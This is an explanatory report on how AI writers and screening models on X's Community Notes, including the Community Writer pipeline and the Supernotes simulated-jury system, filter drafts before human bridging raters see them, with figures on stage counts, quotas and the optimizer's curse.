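# How AI screening of candidate notes and statements changes what human bridging raters approve

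## How bridging ratings work and where an AI screen enters

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post for everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The programme started in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced versions of it. Polis, an online consultation tool, applies the same type of rule to group deliberation. It sorts participants into opinion clusters and promotes the statements that win agreement across clusters. A *bridging rating* is a human rating that feeds into such a rule, and a *candidate* is a draft note or statement that could go before the raters.

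In September 2025 X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes. An AI writer can draft far more notes than volunteers have time to rate, so its operator has good reason to use a second model to estimate how people would rate each draft and hold back those likely to fail. Humans still do all the rating, but only after a model has removed some of the drafts, and the effect of that screening can't be determined from the ratings alone.

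### Who proposes, who rates, and what the verdicts mean

New contributors to Community Notes start as raters. They can write notes once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the programme runs in different languages. Raters mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags that give a reason, such as argumentative language. X states on its help page that its teams cannot edit the notes.

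Every note has one of three statuses. A note with Helpful status (in full, "Currently Rated Helpful") appears publicly below the post. A note gets Not Helpful status when raters broadly agree to reject it. All other notes stay at Needs More Ratings, where only contributors see them. A note's status usually freezes after two weeks.

Needs More Ratings covers both notes with many conflicting ratings and notes with hardly any. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a description of the system by X's own staff, puts the practical minimum at about ten ratings for Helpful and five for Not Helpful. In June 2026, 54 per cent of the notes at Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten ratings, so they could hardly have reached Helpful status however good they were. Among human-written notes that had collected ten ratings or reached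 a verdict, 10.4 per cent were Helpful, 9.0 per cent were Not Helpful, and roughly four in five were neither. The main argument for an AI screen is that it would save raters' attention, which is scarce.

### Why a majority is not enough

Birdwatch started with a plain vote, in which a note passed if at least 84 per cent of its raters marked it helpful, according to Baxter, Coleman and colleagues in *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the design team. A plain vote has two weaknesses. First, X publishes the ratings and the code, so an organised group can work out how many votes a note needs and supply them. Second, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch* that contributors found most of the notes they rated while browsing Twitter, which made followers of a post's author much more likely to rate notes on it. A large majority among like-minded raters is weak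 evidence that other people would find the note helpful.

Wojcik and colleagues, who built the bridging algorithm that replaced the 84 per cent rule, compared the two in survey experiments on Twitter users outside the programme. In the December 2021 wave, people who saw a note chosen by the 84 per cent rule were 22 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 41 per cent for notes chosen by the bridging algorithm. Respondents also found the algorithm's notes more helpful than those of the simpler rules, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the algorithm's effect, since the team used the same wave to choose it from several candidates. In a new wave in April 2022, the reduction was about 26 per cent, although that wave included notes that scored too low for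 public display, which may have lowered the figure.

### The rating model

The bridging algorithm estimates how much of each rating the rater's viewpoint can explain, and scores the note on what is left over. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

where an actual rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The term μ is the general tendency of all raters to mark notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of this particular rater. The *rater factor* f_u places the rater on the main axis of disagreement, and f_n places the note on the same axis. Their product is positive when rater and note lie on the same side and negative when they lie on opposite sides. That leaves i_n, the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint accounts for. This is the note's *helpfulness score*.

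A note receives Helpful status if it scores 0.40 or more, Not Helpful if it scores −0.08 or less, and Needs More Ratings if it scores in between. Wojcik and colleagues set these thresholds in 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses them when it reruns the core of the published code.

The software receives no party labels. It learns all the terms together from the table of past ratings, by searching for the values that make the total cost over all ratings as small as possible. If *e* is the gap between the actual and the predicted rating, the cost of a single rating is

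$$e^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

The first part is prediction error, and the rest penalises large values. The penalty on the three intercepts (μ, i_u and i_n) is five times as heavy as the penalty on the two factors. The algorithm therefore attributes a note's approval to viewpoint wherever viewpoint can explain it, and that approval adds little to the note's helpfulness score.

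In an invented example, μ is 0.2 and ten raters of average leniency, all on the same side with a rater factor of 1, mark a note helpful. This leaves 0.8 of each rating to explain, and a large f_n would explain it as well as a large i_n but with a smaller penalty. With the raters' values held fixed, the penalised error is lowest at f_n = 0.65 and i_n = 0.13. The note therefore falls far short of 0.40, although the approval was unanimous and would have satisfied the old 84 per cent rule. If five of the ten are instead on the other side, at −1, and also approve, any note factor that raises the prediction for one half lowers it for the other. Viewpoint then explains nothing, and the helpfulness score rises to about 0.70. If those five mark the note not helpful, the score is about 0.26 and the note stays at Needs More Ratings.

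Notes that raters on both sides approve tend to be concrete. Baxter gives an example that even people who disagree about most things can accept: a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years ago, not the current conflict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) treats the note factor as a measure of how polarised a note's ratings are.

The model has one axis. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second lowered the prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still uses a single axis to avoid overfitting. A note can therefore win approval from raters at both ends of the main axis without bridging some other division. Not all ratings count, either. In the 2022 version, the algorithm ran twice, and between runs it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent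 of the time, along with contributors whose own notes had done badly. This removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

The data and code are public, so outsiders can check how the algorithm assigns statuses to notes. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and matched 99.7 per cent of the actual statuses. Such openness is unusual, but it covers only submitted notes. If an operator's model discards a draft before submission, the draft receives no ratings and does not appear in the public data.

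### What a screener is

A *screener* is any model that selects which candidates human raters see. It can prevent a note from getting Helpful status but cannot grant that status.

A screener can be built as a *simulated jury*, in which a model predicts the ratings that many individual people with different viewpoints would give a draft, then combines them into a verdict. In the formula above, these predictions stand in for real ratings from both sides, and the result is a predicted helpfulness score. Li, De and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, where they propose using the predicted score as a reward for training AI writers. A screener can use the same score to decide which drafts go forward.

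An *outcome predictor* takes a post and a draft note and estimates how likely the note is to end up Helpful, without modeling individual raters. One example is ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X offers to all AI writers. X trained it on past rating tags and final note statuses to judge whether a note addresses the claims in a post without expressing opinion.

The choice affects how easily an operator can audit the screen. When a simulated jury rejects a draft, the operator can look up which simulated raters objected and compare them with real raters of similar outlook. An outcome predictor returns a single number. A low number might mean that the draft is badly sourced, that it pleases only one camp, or that too few people will see the post to produce ten ratings. The last is possible because the training data labels notes with too few ratings Needs More Ratings, the same label it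 gives contested notes.

Some filters now in use apply written criteria instead of predicting ratings. They still determine what raters see, so they count as screeners.

### Where a screener can act

AI screening can begin when the system chooses which posts to write notes on. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer whose language model first decided whether a post needed a note. They instructed it to decline posts that were mostly opinion or personal experience, and to lean towards "no note needed" when unsure. X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, produced 52 per cent of the notes that became Helpful in June 2026. It chooses posts with a predictor that estimates, from a post's content, author and audience, whether any note on it would reach Helpful status. Posts that few people will see are rejected at this stage because a note on them would attract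 too few raters, whatever it said. Rejected posts never get a draft, so there is no text to inspect later.

When the writer does go ahead, it often produces several drafts and submits one. In the Community Writer, ClaimOpinion picks the best of up to three drafts from each writing model. Raters might also have approved the drafts it didn't pick. A selection rule that always picks the same kind of draft can therefore narrow what raters see, even if it rejects nothing as unfit.

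The next stage rejects some drafts outright. The Community Writer does this with a model trained to predict Helpful status and with other checks, such as whether a draft repeats a pattern that recently failed or whether the images in the cited source match those in the post. People can also screen drafts at this stage. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (Renée DiResta, 2026) describes a system for election rumours in which several models triage posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta then approves each note herself before it goes to the raters.

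The last chance to screen a note comes after submission, when an AI writer can withdraw it if the first ratings suggest it will fail. The Community Writer does this with a statistical model that counts early ratings separately for raters at either end of the main axis and in the middle, and it can act on as few as three ratings. Unlike drafts screened out earlier, a withdrawn note has been judged by humans, but only by the first few raters.

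X's rules push every large AI writer towards screening of this kind. Miller and colleagues define a writer's hit rate as its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by all its notes that count. A writer may submit 50 notes a day at a hit rate of 10 per cent, and 500 at 20 per cent. Human writers average about 1.4 per cent by the same measure. A writer that wants to submit many notes has to predict raters' judgements well, and the quota doesn't penalise it for holding back a good draft.

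### Humans as the only judges

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a division of labour in which humans and AI systems both write notes, all notes enter the same pool, and only humans rate them. They argue that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates a note rather than who drafts it, so a machine can take over much of the drafting without turning the programme into top-down fact-checking. They also expected three problems: writers that learn to sound helpful without being accurate, notes that converge on one inoffensive style, and more notes than people can rate.

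To address that overload, they suggest a prescreening layer that would steer raters towards the posts that matter most and show them a small, varied selection of the notes available for each post. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with another part of the argument. Li and colleagues say that human oversight survives because the community judges *all* notes, whereas with prescreening the community would judge only the notes that got through. Miller and colleagues likewise stress that AI writing changes how notes are produced but leaves the decision to show them with the raters. That accurately describes the publication rule, which guarantees that no note appears without human approval. However, the rule does not protect a note that raters would have approved but never saw.

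Anyone who runs or evaluates such a screen therefore needs to know how many of the rejected candidates people would have approved, and whether they come disproportionately from one viewpoint. They also need to know whether screening changes the ratings themselves. Raters who no longer see weak notes may become stricter or more trusting. Even if raters don't change, a different pool of notes could alter the scores, because the algorithm learns every term from the same table of ratings. The hardest question is whether approval can validate the screener, since even a high approval rate among the notes that passed includes no ratings of the notes it rejected.

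## Counting what each stage of a screen removes

The most detailed public count of an AI screen comes from X's own note writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues followed posts through its stages from 2 to 29 June 2026, keeping the code, models and post feeds unchanged. They also build and run the system, so the figures are self-reported. X has published the code and prompts, so outsiders can check how each stage works, but they cannot recount the discarded drafts.

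### From a feed of posts to a submitted note

X offers AI writers four feeds of posts, sorted by how strongly users have signalled that a post may be misleading. A post can enter the largest feed after one user asks Grok, X's chatbot, whether it is true. The smallest feed contains only posts on which several users have explicitly requested a note. Posts start in the largest feed and move to smaller ones as requests accumulate, so the smaller feeds have a higher share of misleading posts but receive them later. The median post is about three hours old in the largest feed and ten hours old in the smallest.

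The Community Writer first scores posts with the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note from any writer. The cut-off varies by feed, and the smallest feed skips this step.

Two language models then research the remaining posts: Grok 4.20, working from a detailed prompt, and CN Grok, a version that X trained further on Community Notes data. Either can decline to write if the post needs no context or good sources are unavailable. Otherwise it writes up to three drafts, and the outcome predictor ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft. A post can therefore have six drafts, four of which are dropped at this stage.

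The drafts that remain face a series of models that Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is a Grok model that X trained to predict whether a note will become Helpful on a particular post. The system runs it five times per draft and is more lenient where users have shown more demand for a note.
- The Recent Context Rejector, also run five times, compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and its 100 latest failures. The failures include notes that the system deleted because of early ratings, so a mistaken deletion can count against later drafts that resemble the deleted note.
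- The Screenshot Rejector checks sources on posts with images or video. If a draft claims that a picture is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same picture. A draft that fails gets three more runs and has to pass all of them.
- The Revision Rejector acts only on second attempts. The Community Writer tries to improve its notes one hour and three hours after submission if they are not yet Helpful, and this rejector blocks new versions that differ too little from the original.

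A draft can pass every check and still not be submitted. When both language models produce a passing draft, the system submits the one from CN Grok. In June, it also allowed the Grok 4.20 draft to be submitted, but only on a random 10 per cent of posts.

After a note is submitted, the Deletion Model checks its ratings every 60 seconds. If the note has three or four ratings, the model deletes it only when it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. With five or more ratings, the model applies a lower threshold. Because a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, the model can delete it well before it has enough ratings to be approved.

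### The largest and smallest feeds compared

The table shows how many posts reached each stage in June, according to counts from Miller and colleagues. Each percentage is the share of posts in the row above that remained.

| Stage | Largest feed | Smallest feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 | 11,995 |
| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 (17.1%) | 11,995 (model not used) |
| No earlier note by the Community Writer | 116,599 (almost 100%) | 8,613 (71.8%) |
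| At least one draft | 76,787 (65.9%) | 6,938 (80.6%) |
| At least one note submitted | 8,981 (11.7%) | 1,969 (28.4%) |
| At least one Helpful note | 946 (10.5%) | 206 (10.5%) |

In the largest feed, the Notable Post Model removed 566,240 posts, more than four in five. The writers declined about a third of the remainder. Of the 76,787 posts that got a draft, 67,806 (88 per cent) had no note submitted, so human raters never saw anything the system had written for them on that pass. One in every 722 posts that entered the feed got a Helpful note.

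The smallest feed lost far fewer posts. Its posts had already attracted several requests, and the writers drafted notes for four in five of those without an earlier note. Later checks stopped 72 per cent of the posts with drafts, and one post in 58 ended with a Helpful note.

Raters nevertheless approved notes on the same share of submitted posts in both feeds, 10.5 per cent. The operator had aimed for something like this. The Community Writer sets higher thresholds for ClaimOpinion and the Helpfulness Rejector on the larger feeds, where misleading posts are rarer, to keep the approval rate up. The same draft could therefore pass in one feed and fail in another. The approval rate is also a poor guide to how much a screen has removed, since it was the same in both feeds even though the amounts removed were very different. Stage counts cannot show how many of the unseen drafts raters would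 have approved.

These counts refer to posts, and the number of drafts is larger. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts the June output at about 240,000 draft notes, which matches the sum of the posts with a draft across all feeds, retries and revisions. With up to six drafts per post, the largest feed alone could have produced as many as 460,000 drafts. Adding up the feeds also counts some posts more than once, because a post whose draft fails in the largest feed can return in a smaller one, and a post that the system first handled within 45 minutes of publication can get a second attempt later. Some of the 67,806 posts may therefore have received a note after all.

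The step from draft to submission is also the hardest to audit. Miller and colleagues evaluate the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model separately, but report only a combined result for the stages in between. An auditor would want to know how many drafts each of those stages removes. If the Screenshot Rejector removes most of them, the main problem is sourcing, which the operator could fix with better research. If the Helpfulness Rejector does, the outcome depends mostly on one model's prediction of what raters like, which is much harder to check.

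### Why operators screen

The public argument for screening is that raters are volunteers with limited time. More than half of the notes with Needs More Ratings status in June had fewer than ten ratings. DiResta reports that 88 per cent of all notes now have that status, and that this share has been fairly stable for three years.

Writing more notes does little to solve this. Before X admitted AI writers, the most prolific contributor in English was a bot-like account that flagged crypto scams. It submitted more than 43,000 notes between 2021 and March 2025, and only 3.1 per cent of them went public, according to a Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas report covered by Fortune (2025).

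The argument is weaker for notes that get few ratings, because holding back a note that only three people would rate saves little effort. Low counts can also reflect a choice, since contributors are free to skip notes they don't find helpful, as Miller and colleagues point out. Screening should save more effort on notes on popular posts that would otherwise collect dozens of conflicting ratings and never reach a verdict.

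X's daily limit on notes also gives operators a private reason to screen. The limit grows much faster than the hit rate, from 15 notes at a 5 per cent hit rate to 50 at 10 per cent, 200 at 15 per cent and 500 at 20 per cent.

Suppose a writer produces 1,000 drafts a day, of which raters would approve 100 and leave the rest unresolved, and every submitted note gets enough ratings to count. Without a screen, the writer's hit rate is 10 per cent, which limits it to 50 submissions a day, and about five become Helpful. If a screen passes 50 of the good drafts and 200 of the others, the hit rate rises to 20 per cent. This raises the quota enough for the writer to submit all 250 drafts, and 50 become Helpful. The screen removes half of the good drafts but increases the number of Helpful notes tenfold.

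Early deletion helps a writer for a similar reason. A deleted note still counts in the total, but it can no longer receive a Not Helpful verdict, which would be subtracted from the Helpful count. A writer with 100 counted notes, 15 of them Helpful and 9 Not Helpful, has a hit rate of 6 per cent and may submit 22 notes a day. If it had deleted those nine before their verdicts, its hit rate would be 15 per cent and its limit 200, although X lets the limit rise only to five times the writer's recent daily average.

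A writer's limit also drops to five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts were Not Helpful, and to two if eight of its last ten were. To use the largest feed or see ratings in real time, a writer needs at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes over the previous 90 days.

Independent developers respond to the same pressures. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* lists much better filtering of bad notes as a next step for an early AI note writer. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* follows a bot in a public daily log. The bot declines to write notes on most of the posts it reads.

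### What the screen buys

In June the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that became Helpful, but its notes received 22 per cent of the ratings. It therefore produced almost four times as many Helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined.

Higher approval explains only part of that advantage. The same shares imply that the Community Writer's notes became Helpful about 1.6 times as often as other notes. The larger part comes from its notes each collecting only about 40 per cent as many ratings as other notes. The Deletion Model probably explains some of this, because a deleted note stops collecting ratings. Much of the saving in ratings may therefore come from ending the evaluation of weak notes early.

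However, the June figures do not isolate the effect of the screen, because a better writing model or a better choice of posts would raise the same numbers as a stricter screen. Miller and colleagues report no period with the rejectors switched off, and CN Grok had already learned from past ratings what people find helpful. They also acknowledge comparing AI writers without controlling for operating costs or for the feeds each writer used.

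The two accounts seem to disagree about the quality of the submitted notes. Miller and colleagues find that the Community Writer has the highest Helpful rate of any group of writers. DiResta finds that about 9 per cent of its notes, including deleted ones, become Helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI bots and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers. Different denominators explain at least some of the gap. Miller and colleagues leave out notes that have too few ratings and no verdict, unless the writer deleted them. They also compare groups, so a few very good human writers can have higher Helpful rates than the Community Writer even if human writers as a group do not. The case for the screen therefore rests more on scale and on saving ratings than on unusually good notes.

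### A shared test for AI writers

ClaimOpinion also affects AI writers other than the Community Writer, because every new one must satisfy it before its notes can go to raters. X checks the writer's 50 most recent test notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. ClaimOpinion then scores each note, and X compares the scores with those of past Helpful notes. At least 30 per cent of the test notes must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30 per cent may score below the 5th percentile.

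The ClaimOpinion check is fairly easy to pass. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, five failed the check, 13 never submitted the 50 test notes, 15 qualified but never published a note, and 32 published notes for rating.

ClaimOpinion's indirect influence could be greater. X lets developers have a draft scored before submitting it, so a writer can keep revising until the draft gets a good ClaimOpinion score, both before and after admission. The Community Writer uses the same model to choose between drafts and reject weak ones. If ClaimOpinion wrongly treats some kinds of factual note as opinion, many writers will learn to avoid those kinds at the same time. Adding AI writers would then increase the variety of notes raters see by less than the number of accounts suggests.

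The effect is hard for outside researchers to measure, because when a developer revises a draft after a low score, the earlier version isn't public. X has published the code for training ClaimOpinion, though, so researchers can study how it scores different kinds of notes.

### Who runs the AI writers

Early reports described AI note writing as something outsiders did. In November 2025, Indicator, which covers online deception and open-source investigation, found that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had become the top contributor. It had written 1,143 notes, of which 174 were Helpful, while the leading human had 105 Helpful notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported a Tow Center analysis in which eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. The Review explained that anyone could create such a bot if they had a verified phone number and email address and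 were not already a contributor.

By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3 per cent of visible notes. DiResta and Indicator's editors reported in October that X itself ran six of the AI accounts. In September, those six wrote more than 90 per cent of all AI notes and 55 per cent of all Helpful notes, whether by AI or humans. Indicator had earlier described the change as a shift of power to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", which proved wrong. X's engineers had published a description of the Community Writer in September, along with its code, which lists the accounts it uses.

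X therefore sets the admission test, the quota and the feeds, and operates the writer that produces most of what the public sees. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer gets no special treatment. It uses the public interface and has to qualify and meet the same quota as any other writer. DiResta, who runs her own AI writer, replies that X has advantages the rules don't remove. Posts on X are among the most cited sources in notes, and outsiders have to pay for Grok or for access to X's data to find them, while X's engineers can find them for free.

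Both descriptions can be accurate. Across all feeds, retries and revisions, the Community Writer drafted notes on about 66 posts for every post that ended with a Helpful note. It submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day, almost three times the daily maximum for one account. Few volunteers could pay for that much discarded work, so a strict screen favours the operator who can produce drafts most cheaply, even when the same rules apply to everyone.

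These counts leave out Collaborative Notes, another AI drafting system on X. An established contributor flags a post and a language model drafts a note, which the community can then rate and help revise. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), before anyone rates the drafts, automatic checks reject those that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or score low on a model's estimate of accuracy. Notes by human writers skip these checks, and some posts have only human-written notes.

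### Counts an operator should publish

The June figures supply some of what an outside auditor needs, and their gaps suggest the rest. An operator should publish:

- the number of distinct posts or questions received, counting each once however many feeds or retries it goes through;
- the number dropped before drafting, with removals by a model separate from refusals by the writer;
- the number of drafts written, as well as the number of posts with at least one draft;
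- the number of drafts that lost to another draft for the same post, separate from those that failed a check;
- the number that failed each check, and how many of those passed all the others;
- the number of notes withdrawn after submission, and how many ratings each had at the time;
- the final verdicts, with unresolved notes split into those with fewer than ten ratings and those with more;
- the thresholds in force, with the date of every change.

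## Picking the best of many drafts with a simulated jury

The Community Writer produces six drafts for a post, and up to four of them drop out only because another draft scored higher. In this technique, called *best-of-n* selection, a system writes n candidates, a model scores them all, and only the top scorer goes forward. A team from the University of Washington, X and Google DeepMind brought it to Community Notes in 2024 with a system that wrote 100 drafts per post and used a simulated jury to choose one. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and two experiments in which people judged its choices.

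### How the system makes a Supernote

De and colleagues wanted to use the helpful material in notes that are never published. On 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note, no note had won enough support for publication. The researchers suspected that some notes were too one-sided and others contained only part of the relevant context. A *Supernote* combines several existing notes on a post into a new one.

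The writing model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, receives the post and some of its notes, along with their ratings and the reasons raters gave. The system includes only notes that label the post misleading and still have Needs More Ratings status. The model is prompted to write a single note of at most 280 characters that would appeal to people with different opinions and adds no new facts. The system varies which notes it includes and their order to produce 100 different drafts.

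A neural network then predicts how individual raters would judge each draft. Its input is 1,026 numbers. The post and the draft are each represented by 512 numbers, called an *embedding*, which are similar for similar texts. The last two numbers are the rater's leniency and rater factor from the Community Notes model, so two raters with the same pair of values get identical predictions. De and colleagues used 2.1 million public ratings of English-language notes, training the network on the oldest 80 per cent and keeping the newest 10 per cent for the final test.

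For each draft, the system assembles a jury by picking raters at random from the public data. The network estimates how likely each juror is to answer helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the system draws an answer at random using those probabilities. Always taking the most likely answer would exaggerate agreement. If every juror had a 60 per cent chance of finding a draft helpful, the verdict would be unanimous. When De and colleagues always took the most likely answer, the jury's scores for past notes were off by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.09 when they drew the answers at random.

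The system next turns the jurors' answers into a predicted helpfulness score. It already has each juror's leniency and rater factor, so only the draft's own two terms are unknown. If r_u is the simulated rating of juror *u*, the system looks for the values of i_n and f_n that best fit

$$r_u - \mu - i_u \approx i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

across the whole jury. This is an ordinary straight-line regression. The left side is what remains of a rating after the general tendency and the juror's leniency, and the line shows how that remainder changes with viewpoint. Its slope is f_n, and its height at the middle of the main axis is i_n, the helpfulness score. Drafts that both sides like produce a high, flat line.

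Drafts must also pass several checks. A language model checks for biased language, speculation and opinion, while simpler tests check the length and confirm that the links work and come from the original notes. Invalid links were the most common fault, at 8 per cent. The system then selects the highest-scoring draft that passes.

Supernotes appeared at a conference in 2025, and Miller and colleagues list it among the AI approaches that researchers have tested only outside a live platform. In a later 2025 paper, Li and colleagues, a group that includes all four Supernotes authors, proposed training writers on the same type of predicted score. X's Community Writer also picks the best of several drafts, but it uses an outcome predictor instead of a jury.

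### How well the jury predicts raters

The network predicted individual ratings in the held-out data with an AUC of 0.85. This means that, given one "helpful" rating and one other rating, it assigned the higher probability of "helpful" to the correct one about 85 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

Small errors about individual jurors can add up when the jury chooses a note. De and colleagues tested this on 2,000 held-out notes by checking how often the jury's favourite on a post also had the highest actual helpfulness score. The two matched 70 per cent of the time, almost twice the rate expected from guessing. They matched on 76 per cent of posts with two notes, 73 per cent with three and 49 per cent with more than three.

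With four or more notes, a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time, so 49 per cent accuracy is useful. Some of the misses may also come from noise in the actual scores. But finding the best of 100 drafts is much harder than finding the best of four notes, especially when one model wrote all the drafts from the same material. The network also learned from notes written by people, and its accuracy on those may not carry over to machine-written text.

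### The test against existing notes

For the main experiment, De and colleagues recruited 42 adults in the United States, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100. The Supernote and the best existing note appeared under each post, in random order and without labels. Participants rated both notes, giving 1,008 ratings in total, and then said which was more helpful.

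Participants chose the Supernote 75.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 71 to 79 per cent. When they had rated both notes helpful, they still chose the Supernote 68.9 per cent of the time. They also judged the Supernotes better on sources, clarity, coverage, context and tone.

However, a post entered the test only if the jury scored its Supernote above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful status, and above the best existing note. De and colleagues do not report how many posts failed this condition. The rule makes sense for a system that would submit only notes with a high predicted score, but it means the 75.2 per cent comes entirely from posts where the jury had already predicted a win. It does not show how often the method would produce a better note on posts in general.

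The competition was also limited. De and colleagues left out posts that already had a Helpful note. They also picked the best existing note from the ratings available one hour after the third note appeared, so they might have missed a stronger note that arrived later.

Even on the selected posts, the result does not isolate the jury's contribution. The Supernotes had two advantages over the existing notes, because a language model had merged material from several notes and the jury had then picked the best of 100 drafts. Participants might have preferred almost any of the merged drafts to the existing notes.

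### The test against a random draft

A smaller follow-up comes closer to measuring what the jury adds. De and colleagues asked 20 new participants to choose between the Supernote for a post and a random draft from those the same language model had written for that post. Each participant judged 20 posts from a set of 40. Participants chose the Supernote in 61.5 per cent of the 400 comparisons, with a confidence interval of 57 to 66 per cent.

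Here both texts had the same author and drew on the same pool of notes, so the difference must come from how the system selected the Supernote. If the jury's scores were worthless, we would expect a result of 50 per cent. This comparison is therefore better evidence of the jury's value than the 75.2 per cent figure is. An operator could test any other screener against a random choice in the same way.

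Some of the jury's apparent advantage may come from the rule checks, since the random drafts seem to have come straight from the writing model without going through them. The effect is probably small. Even if 8 per cent of the random drafts had invalid links and lost every time, the Supernote would still have won about 58 per cent of the other choices.

The jury may have succeeded by favouring drafts with better source notes or better wording. When both drafts came from the same set of notes, the Supernote won 59.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that wording mattered, although the confidence interval extends down to 50 per cent. The follow-up recorded only which draft people preferred, so it cannot show whether the jury's choices had more support across political lines than random drafts, which is what a bridging system needs.

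### Why the highest prediction tends to be too high

De and colleagues measured cross-party support in the main experiment by running the participants' ratings through the Community Notes algorithm. They used ratings of ten divisive notes to place each participant on the main axis. The Supernotes had a mean helpfulness score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best existing notes, but a note scoring 0.32 would stay at Needs More Ratings. The jury had predicted more than 0.40 for every Supernote, so its predictions were too high by at least 0.08 on average.

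Choosing the draft with the highest predicted score is enough to create this kind of gap, even if the predictions are correct on average. Each predicted score is the draft's true score plus some error. A draft is more likely to come first if its error is positive, so the winner's predicted score tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

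When three options are equally good and only their errors differ, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The overestimate is smaller when one option is clearly better, because that option can win without an error in its favor. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to that paper, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart.

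For drafts, suppose that the true scores for a post follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that each prediction adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation e. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). If κ is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's expected scores are

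$$\text{predicted} = m + \kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

$$\text{true} = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,\kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

The fraction in the second line is the part of the winner's lead that is real. The rest is luck.

Suppose the drafts have a mean true score of 0.30, and s and e are both 0.05. The predictions then have a standard deviation of about 0.071. For 100 drafts κ is 2.51, so the winner's expected prediction is 0.30 + 2.51 × 0.071, or about 0.48. On average, only half of its predicted lead over the mean reflects a higher true score, so its expected true score is 0.39. A note predicted to be well above the threshold would on average fall just below it. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of drafts.

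| Drafts per post | Predicted score of the winner | True score of the winner | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Picking the winner is still the right decision, since its true score of 0.39 is much better than the 0.30 of a random draft. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also argues that a choice can be sound even when the estimate of its value is too optimistic. It is a mistake for an operator to treat the winner's predicted score as a forecast of what raters will say.

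The real part of the lead can be much smaller than half. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the average candidate was 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead, depending on the task and model. More test questions reduce the error in that setting. A larger simulated jury helps less, because it averages out the random draws but not any error in the network that predicts all the jurors.

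The entry rule probably added to the overestimate in the Supernotes experiment. If the network overrated every draft on a post, the same draft would still win, but the post would be more likely to clear the 0.40 threshold and enter the test. Hu and Tang calculate the effect of such a threshold for a single candidate whose true value is one standard deviation of error below it. If the candidate passes anyway, its score is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. If that standard deviation were 0.05, drafts with a true score of 0.35 that passed the 0.40 threshold would have predicted scores averaging about 0.43.

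### Other possible causes of the gap

The predicted and human-based scores also come from different calculations. The jury's score comes from plain regression, whereas the Community Notes algorithm penalises large values, which pulls scores towards zero. Suppose raters are evenly divided between the two sides and their ratings average 0.40 after accounting for leniency. Plain regression gives the note a score of 0.40, but the penalty of 0.15 in Wojcik and colleagues' formula reduces it to 0.40 divided by 1.15, or about 0.35. The penalty could therefore explain more than half of a 0.08 gap even if the jury's predictions contained no error.

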